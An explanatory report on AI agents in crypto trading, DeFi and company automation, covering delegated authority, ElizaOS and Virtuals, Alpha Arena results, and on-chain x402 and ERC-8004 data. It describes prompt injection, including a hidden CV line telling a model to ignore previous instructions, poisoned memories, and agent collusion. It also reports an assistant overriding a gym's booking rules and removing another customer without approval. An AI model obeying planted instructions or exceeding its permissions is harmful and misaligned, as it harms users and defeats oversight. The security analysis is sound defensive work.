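# Interacting AI agents in cryptocurrency trading, decentralised finance and company automation: deployments, security exposure and the missing incident record

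## Agents, wallets and delegated authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. Some agents hold and trade cryptocurrency. Others work inside companies, where they process documents, handle customer queries and write code. Both kinds rely on delegated authority, meaning the permissions, credentials or funds that a person, a company or another agent lets them use. Other agents may also read their output or react to it. Their security therefore depends on how much damage an agent can do when it goes wrong, and on whether other agents make that damage more likely or more severe.

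### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and then starts again. "Plans" here describes the kind of text the model produces and does not imply human-like thought.

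Suppose an owner tells a trading agent to keep half of a portfolio in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent reads prices and balances, calculates that ether has fallen to 45 per cent of the portfolio, orders a purchase and reads the result. If the purchase fails because the fee was too low, the agent can use the error message to try again with a higher fee, whereas a script with fixed steps would have stopped.

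The model only produces text. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Other software, the scaffold, connects the model to tools, services and stored memory. Developers can write both themselves or start from a framework such as ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit popular for crypto agents. This surrounding software determines what an agent can do. If the harness offers no tool for sending money, a transfer request from the model has no effect. Developers can also make the harness wait for a person's approval.

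### Direct and indirect interaction

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can affect another. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), agents can affect each other either by communicating directly or by changing an environment they share.

Agents interact directly when they send each other messages or delegate tasks. In a trading team, one agent might summarise the news and another might propose trades based on the summary. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Delegating a task can affect funds or files that the sending agent cannot access, because the receiving agent may control them.

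Agents can interact indirectly, without exchanging messages. When one agent sells a thinly traded token, the price falls, and a second agent may react to the lower price by selling too, even if its developer has never heard of the first agent. Agents can also interact through a shared memory or document, where one may later read as fact whatever another wrote. This indirect route seems to be the more common one in companies, where Reid and colleagues found that assistants interacted far more readily through shared documents, calendars and code than through deliberate links.

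*SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" that orders 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), classes a system as multi-agent if its participants are separately addressable and can affect one another's outputs, regardless of how many models it uses. Two participants can therefore share a model and still be separate agents. A planner, a critic and a verifier that run as steps inside one participant count as one agent, so a product with five named "roles" may contain only one.

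### Keys, signatures and transfers that cannot be called back

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep matching copies of. Anything recorded on it is "on-chain", and on public blockchains anyone can read it. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Ethereum accounts*, a user controls the money in an ordinary account with a private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software derives a public key from the private key, and from that an address, which works like an account number. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key or the address.

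To spend from the account, software combines the private key with the details of a transaction to produce a signature. Anyone can check that signature without seeing the key. The coins never leave the ledger, and what an owner really has is the key. A wallet, as the word is used of agents, is the software or hardware that holds the key and signs with it. (*Ethereum accounts* reserves the word for the application through which a user reaches an account.)

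A valid signature proves that the right key approved that exact transaction. It does not show who or what requested the signature, or why. If an attacker tricks an agent into making a payment, the network treats it as no less valid than a purchase a person made deliberately.

*Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, describes what happens next. The signed instruction names a recipient and an amount, and includes a serial number so that nobody can submit it twice. It goes out to the network and joins a pool of pending transactions. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, then includes it in a block, a batch of transactions. The block later becomes "justified" and then "finalized", after which changing it would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars.

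Besides accounts that people or agents control with a key, Ethereum has accounts that run on code alone, called smart contracts. These programs sit at an address on the blockchain and execute as written when a transaction reaches them. *Introduction to smart contracts* compares them to a vending machine, which releases a snack after receiving money and a selection, without a shopkeeper. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services built from such programs. A transaction to a contract carries its instructions as a string of hexadecimal code, which makes it hard for a human approver to see what it will do. Requiring approval adds little protection if the approver cannot read the transaction. Ethereum developers call approving a transaction in this form "blind signing" and have drafted a standard that lets wallets show a plain-language summary.

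A misdirected cryptocurrency payment can usually be recovered only if the recipient sends it back, because the ledger is hard to rewrite and no intermediary can cancel the payment. *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, consumer advice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), contrasts this with credit cards, whose issuers have a procedure for disputed purchases.

A transaction can look settled before it is. *The Engineer's Guide to Blockchain Finality* (2023), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes reorganisations, in which an attacker displaces recent blocks and the transactions in them vanish. Many applications guard against this by waiting for a set number of blocks, which the company's researchers consider inadequate on most networks. They found two programs, Juno and Pathfinder, that failed to check finality properly. Reorganisations do not help the victim of a mistaken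 transfer, because attackers use them to spend the same coins twice.

Safeguards therefore have to be in place before a transaction is signed. One safeguard is a multi-signature contract, which releases funds only when enough keyholders sign, for example three of five. An agent that holds one of the five keys can sign for a payment but cannot complete it alone.

### The company agent's revocable access

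An agent inside a company gets its authority from accounts and access tokens, which are strings of characters that software presents in place of a password. An administrator can issue and cancel both. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends stricter controls. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and companies should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any key that is not on the register.

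An ordinary blockchain account has no administrator who can cancel a stolen private key, so an owner who suspects that a thief has copied the key has to move the funds before the thief does.

Revoking an agent's permission can stop its next action but does not undo earlier ones, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Even the next action may go ahead if the software checked the agent's permission only once, at start-up. Yang and colleagues point out that credentials or data already passed to other agents can persist after the revocation. A company has backups, a bank it can telephone and staff who can correct a record to help it recover, but the sole holder of a wallet may have none of these.

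### Prompt injection

Handing over this authority is harder because agents do not reliably follow only the instructions of the people they work for. Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the model reads the CV.

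The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because instructions and data arrive as one run of text, from which the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to prioritise instructions over data, or by marking which passages are data. David C thinks these measures may never remove the problem, and that builders should use ordinary code, which the model cannot override, to limit what a model can do after a successful attack.

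One rule of thumb in the article is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges while it does so. An assistant that reads email from strangers would therefore have no access to sensitive tools. The rule is sound but hard to apply to an agent that trades on news or social media, because the agent has to spend its owner's money in response to what strangers write. Its designer can cap the amount or restrict which tokens it trades, but cannot separate the reading from the spending without giving up the product.

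### What an attacker gains, and how fast

Prompt injection can cause an agent with a wallet or a finance login to make a payment, whereas a chatbot with no tools would only give a bad answer. Speed makes this worse. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through linked agents faster than a person can step in, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. On a blockchain, a warning that arrives after a transfer is final is too late to stop it and is mainly useful for preventing later attacks.

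Researchers studying these failures can count the losses in crypto because the ledger records the amount and the addresses on both sides, but it doesn't record the cause. A thief with a stolen key and an agent acting on a planted instruction can leave the same trace, and telling them apart requires the agent's private logs. Losses inside companies don't leave even this public trace.

### When interaction is the cause

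A failure in a system with several agents may not be caused by their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, most of which can be tested by cutting the link between the agents and running the case again.

| Role of interaction | If the link is cut | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | A planted web page makes a trading agent buy a worthless token, as it would have done with no other agent running. |
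| Amplified | The failure remains possible, but is less likely or does less damage | An office assistant saves a fraudster's bank details to a shared memory, and ten other assistants pay invoices to that account. |
| Created by combination | The failure disappears | One assistant may disclose pay by job title and another may disclose job titles by name, and together they reveal what a colleague earns. |
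| Structurally multi-agent | The question loses its meaning | Two trading agents that should compete keep their prices high together. |

Collusion shows why the last row needs different treatment. A lone agent cannot collude, so removing the other agent also removes the collusion being studied. Researchers have to keep both agents and vary the relation between them, for instance by changing which messages they can exchange.

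Few studies of multi-agent security test whether the interaction between agents contributes to the failures they report. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Twenty-one studied failures that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of those ran a single agent for comparison. Of the 36 that studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation between the agents. Much of the literature therefore shows that an attack works in a multi-agent system, but not whether the other agents contributed to its success. The other agents may even have reduced the risk, as a multi-agent architecture can in some settings, such as when one agent checks another's work.

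Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. This is persuasive as a statement of what is possible, and the pay example above is a small instance, but they do not establish how often it happens. They set out to anticipate threats that the structure of such systems permits but that few people have yet observed.

### Harm that happened and weakness shown in a test

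This report distinguishes realised harm, which is a consequence that a real party suffered, from a demonstrated weakness, which is a failure that someone produced in a test or proof of concept, with no real party known to have been harmed. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* makes a similar distinction for AI in general, between an "incident", which involves actual harm, and a "hazard", which is potentially harmful.

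*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue built from 487 public disclosures about AI agents, records the type of disclosure separately from the outcome, so that it does not count a researcher's proof of concept as damage in the field. Such a catalogue cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures went unpublished. Laboratory tests can measure how often an attack succeeds under test conditions, but not how often anyone attempts it outside the laboratory.

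Realised harm can be very small. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The reported incident involved no attacker and no second agent. By contrast, an experiment in which a planted message passes through five agents and empties a test wallet might teach researchers a great deal about interaction without anyone losing money.

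## How crypto trading agents are built and who decides the trades

Computers traded on financial markets long before language models existed. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides automated trading into three generations: programs that follow written rules, programs that use machine learning to make predictions, and agents that carry out a sequence of tasks, starting with gathering information and sometimes ending with placing the order.

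A rule-based bot might sell a token whenever its price drops 5 per cent in a day. It always responds to the same prices in the same way, so its owner can test it on years of old data before trusting it with money. That test works poorly for a language model, because its answers vary from run to run and its training data may describe the crash used in the test. For example, a test on prices from March 2020 means little if the model has already learned how that month turned out (Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

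A language model's advantage is that it can respond to text, such as a news story or an instruction as loose as "keep this fairly safe", which would be hard to write as a rule. This also exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads. A bot that takes in only prices can be fooled by false prices, but it is not exposed to this attack.

Many jobs in crypto do not need this ability. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) concede in *Eliza*, the paper presenting their ElizaOS toolkit, that rule-based systems can automate almost all the usual tasks, such as transferring tokens and tracking prices. Their case for agents is that writing rules for every detail used to be difficult. A service described as an AI agent may therefore contain very little AI.

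### One trade through ElizaOS

The ElizaOS toolkit became popular in October 2024 through ai16z, an online investment group that built a trading agent with it. The project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) calls the toolkit ElizaOS and the group's trading agent Eliza.

Suppose a user tells an ElizaOS agent to spend 2 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, on a token that people are discussing on social media. Before the model runs, small programs called Providers gather information for it. According to ElizaOS's *Components*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, Providers supply the agent's written character, the time, recent messages, stored facts and a list of available actions. A trading agent also needs Providers for its wallet balance and market prices. The software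 runs the Providers in a set order and combines their results into the model's context. By default, it leaves out Providers that fetch fresh data every time, so a developer who wants live prices may have to request them explicitly.

The model then chooses an Action, a task the software can perform, such as swapping one token for another. The model never handles the private key. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes how ElizaOS keeps keys and passwords inside its plugins, while the model decides which Action to run and when. This makes it harder to extract the key by chatting with the agent. It protects the money less well, because an attacker who can influence the model's choice does not need the key.

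Once the model has chosen an Action, ordinary code does the rest. Each Action has a validation function, which checks whether it may run, and a handler, which carries it out. In the documentation's example of an Action for sending tokens, the check passes if the message contains the word "send" and the characters "0x", which Ethereum addresses start with. The handler then extracts an address and an amount from the message and sends the tokens. This is a teaching example, and developers can write much stricter checks, but it has no spending limit, no list of permitted recipients and no check on who wrote the message. In the simplest sample on the same page, the check always passes.

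In the SOL example, the handler belongs to a plugin that builds the swap, signs it and submits it to the network. The core of ElizaOS cannot trade. Yu and colleagues found more than 90 optional plugins in its registry, including one that swaps tokens on Solana and another that trades on the Hyperliquid exchange.

When the swap is done, the handler reports whether it succeeded. Evaluators run after the agent has responded and can save facts from the conversation to memory. A Provider may give the model those facts before its next decision, so a false memory can lead to a bad trade much later.

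Developers can add safeguards between the model's choice and the signature. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes an ElizaOS component that scores a proposed operation for risk and blocks it if the score falls below a threshold the developer sets. The paper also places human approval just before signing. Gao and colleagues call validation essential for actions with money at stake. Yet one of their design principles is "Roughness is better", meaning that a simple, slightly incomplete solution is better than a complete one that is hard to maintain. This is a reasonable way to build young software quickly, but it leaves much of a payment's safety to whoever writes the plugin.

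### Virtuals Protocol

Virtuals Protocol, which runs on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, combines tools for building agents with a market where the public can buy tokens tied to them. Yu and colleagues describe how each new agent receives a tradable token and a one-of-a-kind token, or NFT, that acts as its identity and has a wallet attached. At first, a formula called a bonding curve sets the tradable token's price, raising it as people buy. Once the token's total value passes a threshold, trading moves to the decentralised exchange Uniswap. Buyers pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, so demand for any agent's token also creates demand for VIRTUAL.

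Virtuals' decision software has a planner that picks among specialised workers, each of which can run a series of functions, including blockchain transactions. A single agent can contain all these parts. Agents interact with one another through another part of Virtuals, the Agent Commerce Protocol, which gives them a standard way to find each other's services and holds payment for their work in escrow until the conditions for its release are met.

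Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, a count that includes any agents since abandoned. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues in an interview that most agents were basic API integrations, which connect to another service's data or functions, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams have an interest in promoting agents, so these admissions are more credible than their advertising.

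### Ten projects and eleven treasuries

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, published in May 2026, examines what the agents behind this market do and who profits from them. Yu and colleagues began with about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, along with AI companies from a fundraising database. They classed 1,035 as DeFi trading or investment agents. To qualify, a project had to use services on an open blockchain, exist mainly for investment and present itself as using AI, a claim the researchers did not test at this stage.

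They then chose ten projects, favouring the largest within each type of strategy while keeping the sample varied. Only three actively traded pooled funds: Eliza, the Virtuals agent Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a contest between models. Two others, Axal and Giza, put users' money into lending and similar services to earn a return. The remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. One, TrueNorth, suggests trades and can make them from a user's wallet, but only with the user's approval. Another, AIXBT, posts trading ideas publicly and is also known for a reported theft.

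The paper concludes that the "vast majority" of agents do not trade autonomously, but ten hand-picked projects cannot show that. The count also depends on what qualifies as trading, since Axal and Giza advertise automated strategies and may move money without anyone choosing each step. At least in this sample, the best-known trading agents controlled much less money than Giza, a service that earns interest. Giza had $6.9 million under management on 30 November 2025, the most of any project for which the paper gives a figure, compared with $138,957 for Eliza. Axelrod's known treasury never held more than $2,244.

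For the financial results, Yu and colleagues used a different but overlapping group of 11 agent treasuries on Solana, seven of them from projects built on ElizaOS. They left out Virtuals because its buyers must first acquire VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to tell which agent they are betting on. They also studied 925,323 token holders, counted as wallets, which are not necessarily individual people.

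They reconstructed each wallet's trades from its daily balances, counting a rise as a purchase at that day's median price and a fall as a sale of the oldest tokens. For example, if a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2, the method treats the $1 tokens as sold, for a gain of $100. If the price then falls to 50 cents, the remaining tokens, which cost $300, are worth $50. The wallet has a paper loss of $250 and an overall loss of $150.

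At the end of February 2026, the treasuries together showed a gain of $34.3 million and the token holders a net loss of $191.7 million. About 62 per cent of wallets lost money. The most successful 1 per cent of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all gains. These figures imply that token holders' gains totalled about $2.2 billion and their losses about $2.4 billion.

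The three largest projects and Aiccelerate DAO, where holders lost the most, show that a treasury's results are only loosely connected to those of its token holders. The combined results for Eliza and Aiccelerate are the paper's average result per wallet multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Treasury | Holders combined | Median wallet | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
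| Eliza | 323,320 | Gain | About −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | Loss | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | Gain | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | Gain | About −$166 million | −$29.69 | 6.2% |

Aiccelerate had about 1 per cent of the wallets but most of the net loss. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. Some of these losses may not reflect money anyone spent, because daily balances don't show whether tokens were bought, given or transferred. An insider who received free tokens appears to have bought them at that day's price and lost money when the price fell.

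The treasury gain is uncertain for a similar reason. The method counts tokens moved elsewhere as sold, and Eliza's treasury peaked at $23.0 million but held only $138,957 by late November 2025. If both figures are right, little of its gain can still have been in the wallet by then.

Even accurate loss figures would reveal little about how well the agents traded, because buying an agent's token does not normally buy a share of its treasury, and the token's price depends mostly on what other people will pay. Axelrod's token peaked at a total value of $22.7 million, about 10,000 times the most its treasury ever held. On average the agents' tokens fell 93 per cent from their highs, while SOL fell 54 per cent from peak to trough. Many people lost money, but the study gives no reason to blame malfunctioning agents, or interactions between agents, for the losses.

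The researchers have ties to the industry they studied. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao is affiliated with Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Pantera also invested in Surf, one of the ten projects, in a $15 million funding round (Fortune, 2025). The paper still reports unflattering numbers, so these ties matter more when assessing the researchers' view that the results reflect an immature market rather than a flaw in the business model.

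### What a public wallet cannot show

Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, so anyone could follow their transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not confirm for any of the four that software had started the trades without human help. A transaction can carry the same valid signature whether the model chose the trade and a plugin signed it, a person typed an order that the model carried out, a person used the key directly, or a simple script made the trade. The toolkit's open-source code is not enough to determine which of these happened, because each agent's developer decides which plugins it uses and does not have to publish the list.

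"Autonomous" can also mean either that software submitted the transaction or that software decided what to trade. Romandini and colleagues separate instruction-following agents from goal-directed ones. An instruction-following agent turns a command such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap" into a transaction, so a person has made the investment decision. A goal-directed agent receives an objective and works out the steps itself. In 2025 Romandini and colleagues still considered goal-directed agents largely experimental.

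Because of this uncertainty, an insider who stole the funds could blame the AI, and a team could credit the AI with trades that a person had picked.

Yu and colleagues suggest ways to make autonomy verifiable. Developers could publish an agent's configuration and keep signed logs that connect each decision to a trade. They could run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which code it ran. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a trade came from the declared program without revealing the program. These measures would be useful, but a person could still tell the declared program what to buy, so the evidence would also have to cover the agent's inputs. Publishing those inputs as they arrive would make it easier for rivals to trade ahead of the agent, which a public wallet already helps them do.

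### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena provides better evidence about what models do with money, because its organiser, the AI company Nof1, gave them real funds under known rules. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the company wanted to find the models' default trading habits, and that simulated trading could not expose every problem of executing real orders.

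Six models took part in the first season of Alpha Arena, which ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. These contracts track a coin's price and have no expiry date. The models could borrow to take positions up to 20 times their stake, and at that level a 5 per cent price move against the position wipes out the stake. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contest, reports that every model had the same instructions and market data, with no access to news and no human intervention.

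Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3 per cent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8 per cent, Grok 4 lost 45.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7 per cent and GPT-5 lost 62.7 per cent. Together the six accounts lost about 28 per cent. Qwen made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on all of them. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* noted that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, whereas Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so more often. These habits may come from the models themselves or from the risk rules in the prompt. Sina reports that small changes in a prompt's wording could sharply alter how often a model traded and how much it risked.

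The next round, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and ended in early December. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests, a total of $320,000 according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. They traded tokens that tracked the prices of US technology shares. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict limits on losses, one allowed maximum leverage, and one let the models see their rivals' balances and rankings.

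Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 performed best, gaining 34.6 per cent in the contest with visible rankings and 12.1 per cent across all four contests. It made 158 trades in the rankings contest. Qwen, which had traded carefully in the first season, was now the busiest trader, making 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

The rankings contest also linked the models most clearly, since each could respond to how the others were doing. Comparing it with the baseline could in principle reveal the effect of that link, but each model ran each contest only once, for about two weeks, and chance alone could produce large differences. Sina concludes that nobody can tell whether Grok traded less because it saw the rankings or because of market conditions.

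Nof1 published the prompts, the models' written reasoning and their orders, and outsiders can check the first season's trades on the blockchain. This is much more than most projects disclose, but Yu and colleagues still include Alpha Arena among the four projects whose autonomy they could not verify. The logs make human involvement harder to hide, but they do not rule it out because they come from the organiser.

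Season 2 had not started as of 27 November 2026, so these year-old results are the contest's latest. AI companies have since released stronger models. In May 2026 Nof1 raised $15 million in a round co-led by SUI Group, a listed company that invests in cryptocurrency. SUI Group says Nof1 will use Season 2 to develop its own models, with web search and more time to reason, and will then launch a consumer platform for trading agents. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software around them. The results support his first claim, but Nof1 has a commercial interest in the second because it plans to sell such software.

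Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 market contests for AI models. The median model made money in only two. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but that can be expected from luck alone when enough models take part. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund with private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when agents do start to work, the public will not hear about it for a while, because anyone who finds a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret.

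## Payments and reputation among agents: what blockchains record

Besides trading, an agent with a wallet can pay for data, computing time or another agent's services, and public blockchains record many of these payments. As with trades, the records do not show whether a language model, a simple script or a person made the decision, so they are not a reliable measure of how much business agents do with each other.

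### How an x402 payment works

x402 is an open standard for charging small sums over the web. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that web servers have long been able to send but rarely used. A trading agent that wants a single price reading could buy it in the following steps, according to the documentation of Coinbase, the crypto exchange behind the standard.

1. The agent requests the price reading.
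2. The seller's server replies that payment is required, and gives the price, the recipient and the payment options.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a payment service that works on the seller's behalf, to check the authorisation.
5. The server does the work and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator relays the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
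6. The server sends the reading and confirms the payment.

Agents usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar. The facilitator can pass on only the transfer the buyer signed, so it cannot redirect the money. The agent also needs no ether for fees. Card payments are a poor fit for such small purchases. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web4 Agent Economy* that the average x402 payment was 5.5 cents, while a typical online card payment costs the merchant 30 cents plus a percentage.

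The seller works before the money arrives, so a faulty server can deliver the work without collecting payment. Jin and colleagues also reviewed problem reports from software projects for agents and blockchains, nine of which concerned payment settlement. In one, the software saved the finished work even though settlement had failed. In another, the software checked the authorisation and ran a paid task but never completed the payment.

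The blockchain records only the transfer in step 5. The request, the reply and the delivery happen elsewhere, so the ledger cannot show whether the buyer received anything.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

In October 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on the Base network, and described the field as maturing rapidly. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had examined a similar number of payments and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

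One study counted 136,708,672 x402 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Because the ledger does not label transfers as x402, the study counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. Without the facilitator requirement, the total value would have been $772 million.

Ling and colleagues then had to separate real purchases from transfers between a payer's own wallets. The usual signs of fake trading are round-the-clock activity, identical small amounts and many wallets with one source of funds. These do not help much here, because a legitimate agent may pay a tenth of a cent per request all night from a wallet that its provider topped up along with thousands of others. The researchers therefore relied mainly on whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group.

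To find the groups, they traced who had funded the wallets that paid each large recipient. If the money came from a source that funded almost nobody else, they put the source, the paying wallets and the recipient in one group. They also grouped batches of addresses with improbably similar endings. They did not count funding from exchanges and other services that fund wallets across the network as a link.

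| Category | Share of settlements | Value | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a cluster that it never left. |
| Internal | 63.78% | $7.4 million | Payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, but some money leaves it. |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | The researchers found no cluster containing both sides. |

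Three wallets made almost all the payments in which a wallet paid itself, about 27 million of them in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster centred on a recipient advertised as lnpay. One funder put in $10,000 and spread it over 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay, worth $415,765 in total, and 98.34 per cent of that money went back to the funder, so the same dollars circulated many times.

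Ling and colleagues would have called the cluster fictitious if the last $6,917 had also stayed inside it. They were right to be cautious, because a company that holds wallets for its customers might settle real purchases this way. They make no claim about any operator's intentions, but they sometimes describe all the internal payments as operators paying themselves, which goes further than their evidence. Treating the clusters supported by only one piece of evidence as possibly independent lowers the fictitious and internal share from 84.98 to 72.38 per cent of settlements.

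### Why the estimate is so wide

Removing only the fictitious payments leaves $20.3 million that could be independent business, and removing internal payments as well leaves $12.8 million. Of that, $187,861 went to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The rest went to addresses that Ling and colleagues could not name, which may belong to private services or ordinary wallet owners.

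The researchers therefore place independent value between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and they cannot narrow the range using the ledger. The lower figure is less certain than the upper one because a seller could have paid itself through wallets that the researchers failed to connect. Some of the $187,861 would then not be independent either.

Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the unattributed activity was manufactured. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, and models trained on those labels classed 87.82 per cent of the unattributed payers as manufactured. But honest and fake agents behave alike, so the labels may only reflect what people expect a fake to look like. They rightly left this result out of their range.

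Inflating the payment count can lift a service in public rankings, which order services by completed payments, and can help sell tokens marketed on payment volume. It is also cheap, since network fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to roughly $355,583, about a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator started charging per settlement, and volume began its largest sustained fall of the period. Some of the big clusters were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

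The number of payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, which is also unexpected in a growing market. Over the same period, payments per payer rose from 23 to 920.

The payments show little sign of agents hiring agents that hire others in turn. Most of the money flowed from a group of wallets to one central recipient, and recipients hardly ever paid their payers back. This pattern suggests that a large payment count is poor evidence of a large network of interacting agents. It does not prove that the activity was faked, because an ordinary shop and its customers would produce the same pattern.

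On-chain counts can also be too low. Circle, which issues USDC, offers an x402 payment method that collects authorisations and settles the net amounts in bulk, so one blockchain transaction can represent many purchases.

### Identities and ratings under ERC-8004

Before an agent pays a stranger, it needs some reason to expect that the stranger will deliver the service. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries through which agents from different organisations could find and assess one another. The first registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

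The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered NFT, which can link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services and how to reach them. The owner can also assign the agent a separate wallet, with a consent signature from that wallet's key. The registry proves which file belongs to which identity, but Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, states that it cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

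The Reputation Registry stores ratings of agents, which any blockchain address can submit except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file, which may include proof of an x402 payment. The registry has no official overall score, so whoever reads the ratings has to decide how to combine them.

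Early drafts required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer. This would have kept out some spam, but agents could have refused permission to customers likely to complain. It also would not have stopped a Sybil attack, in which one party operates under many identities. Ethereum's draft acknowledged this, with the expectation that others would build systems for judging the reviewers.

A third registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and loses a deposit if they report dishonestly. According to Singh (2026) in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, the registry's developers withdrew it for rework. As of September 2026 it was not part of the official deployment, which left ratings as the main evidence.

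### Empty identities and cheap ratings

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. BNB Smart Chain, a network that grew out of the Binance exchange, had the most registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
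| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never linked to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

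Even the agents that list a service may not be running one. On BNB Smart Chain, 91.2 per cent of the agents with a usable description advertised trading or DeFi, but most of them used one of two stock descriptions.

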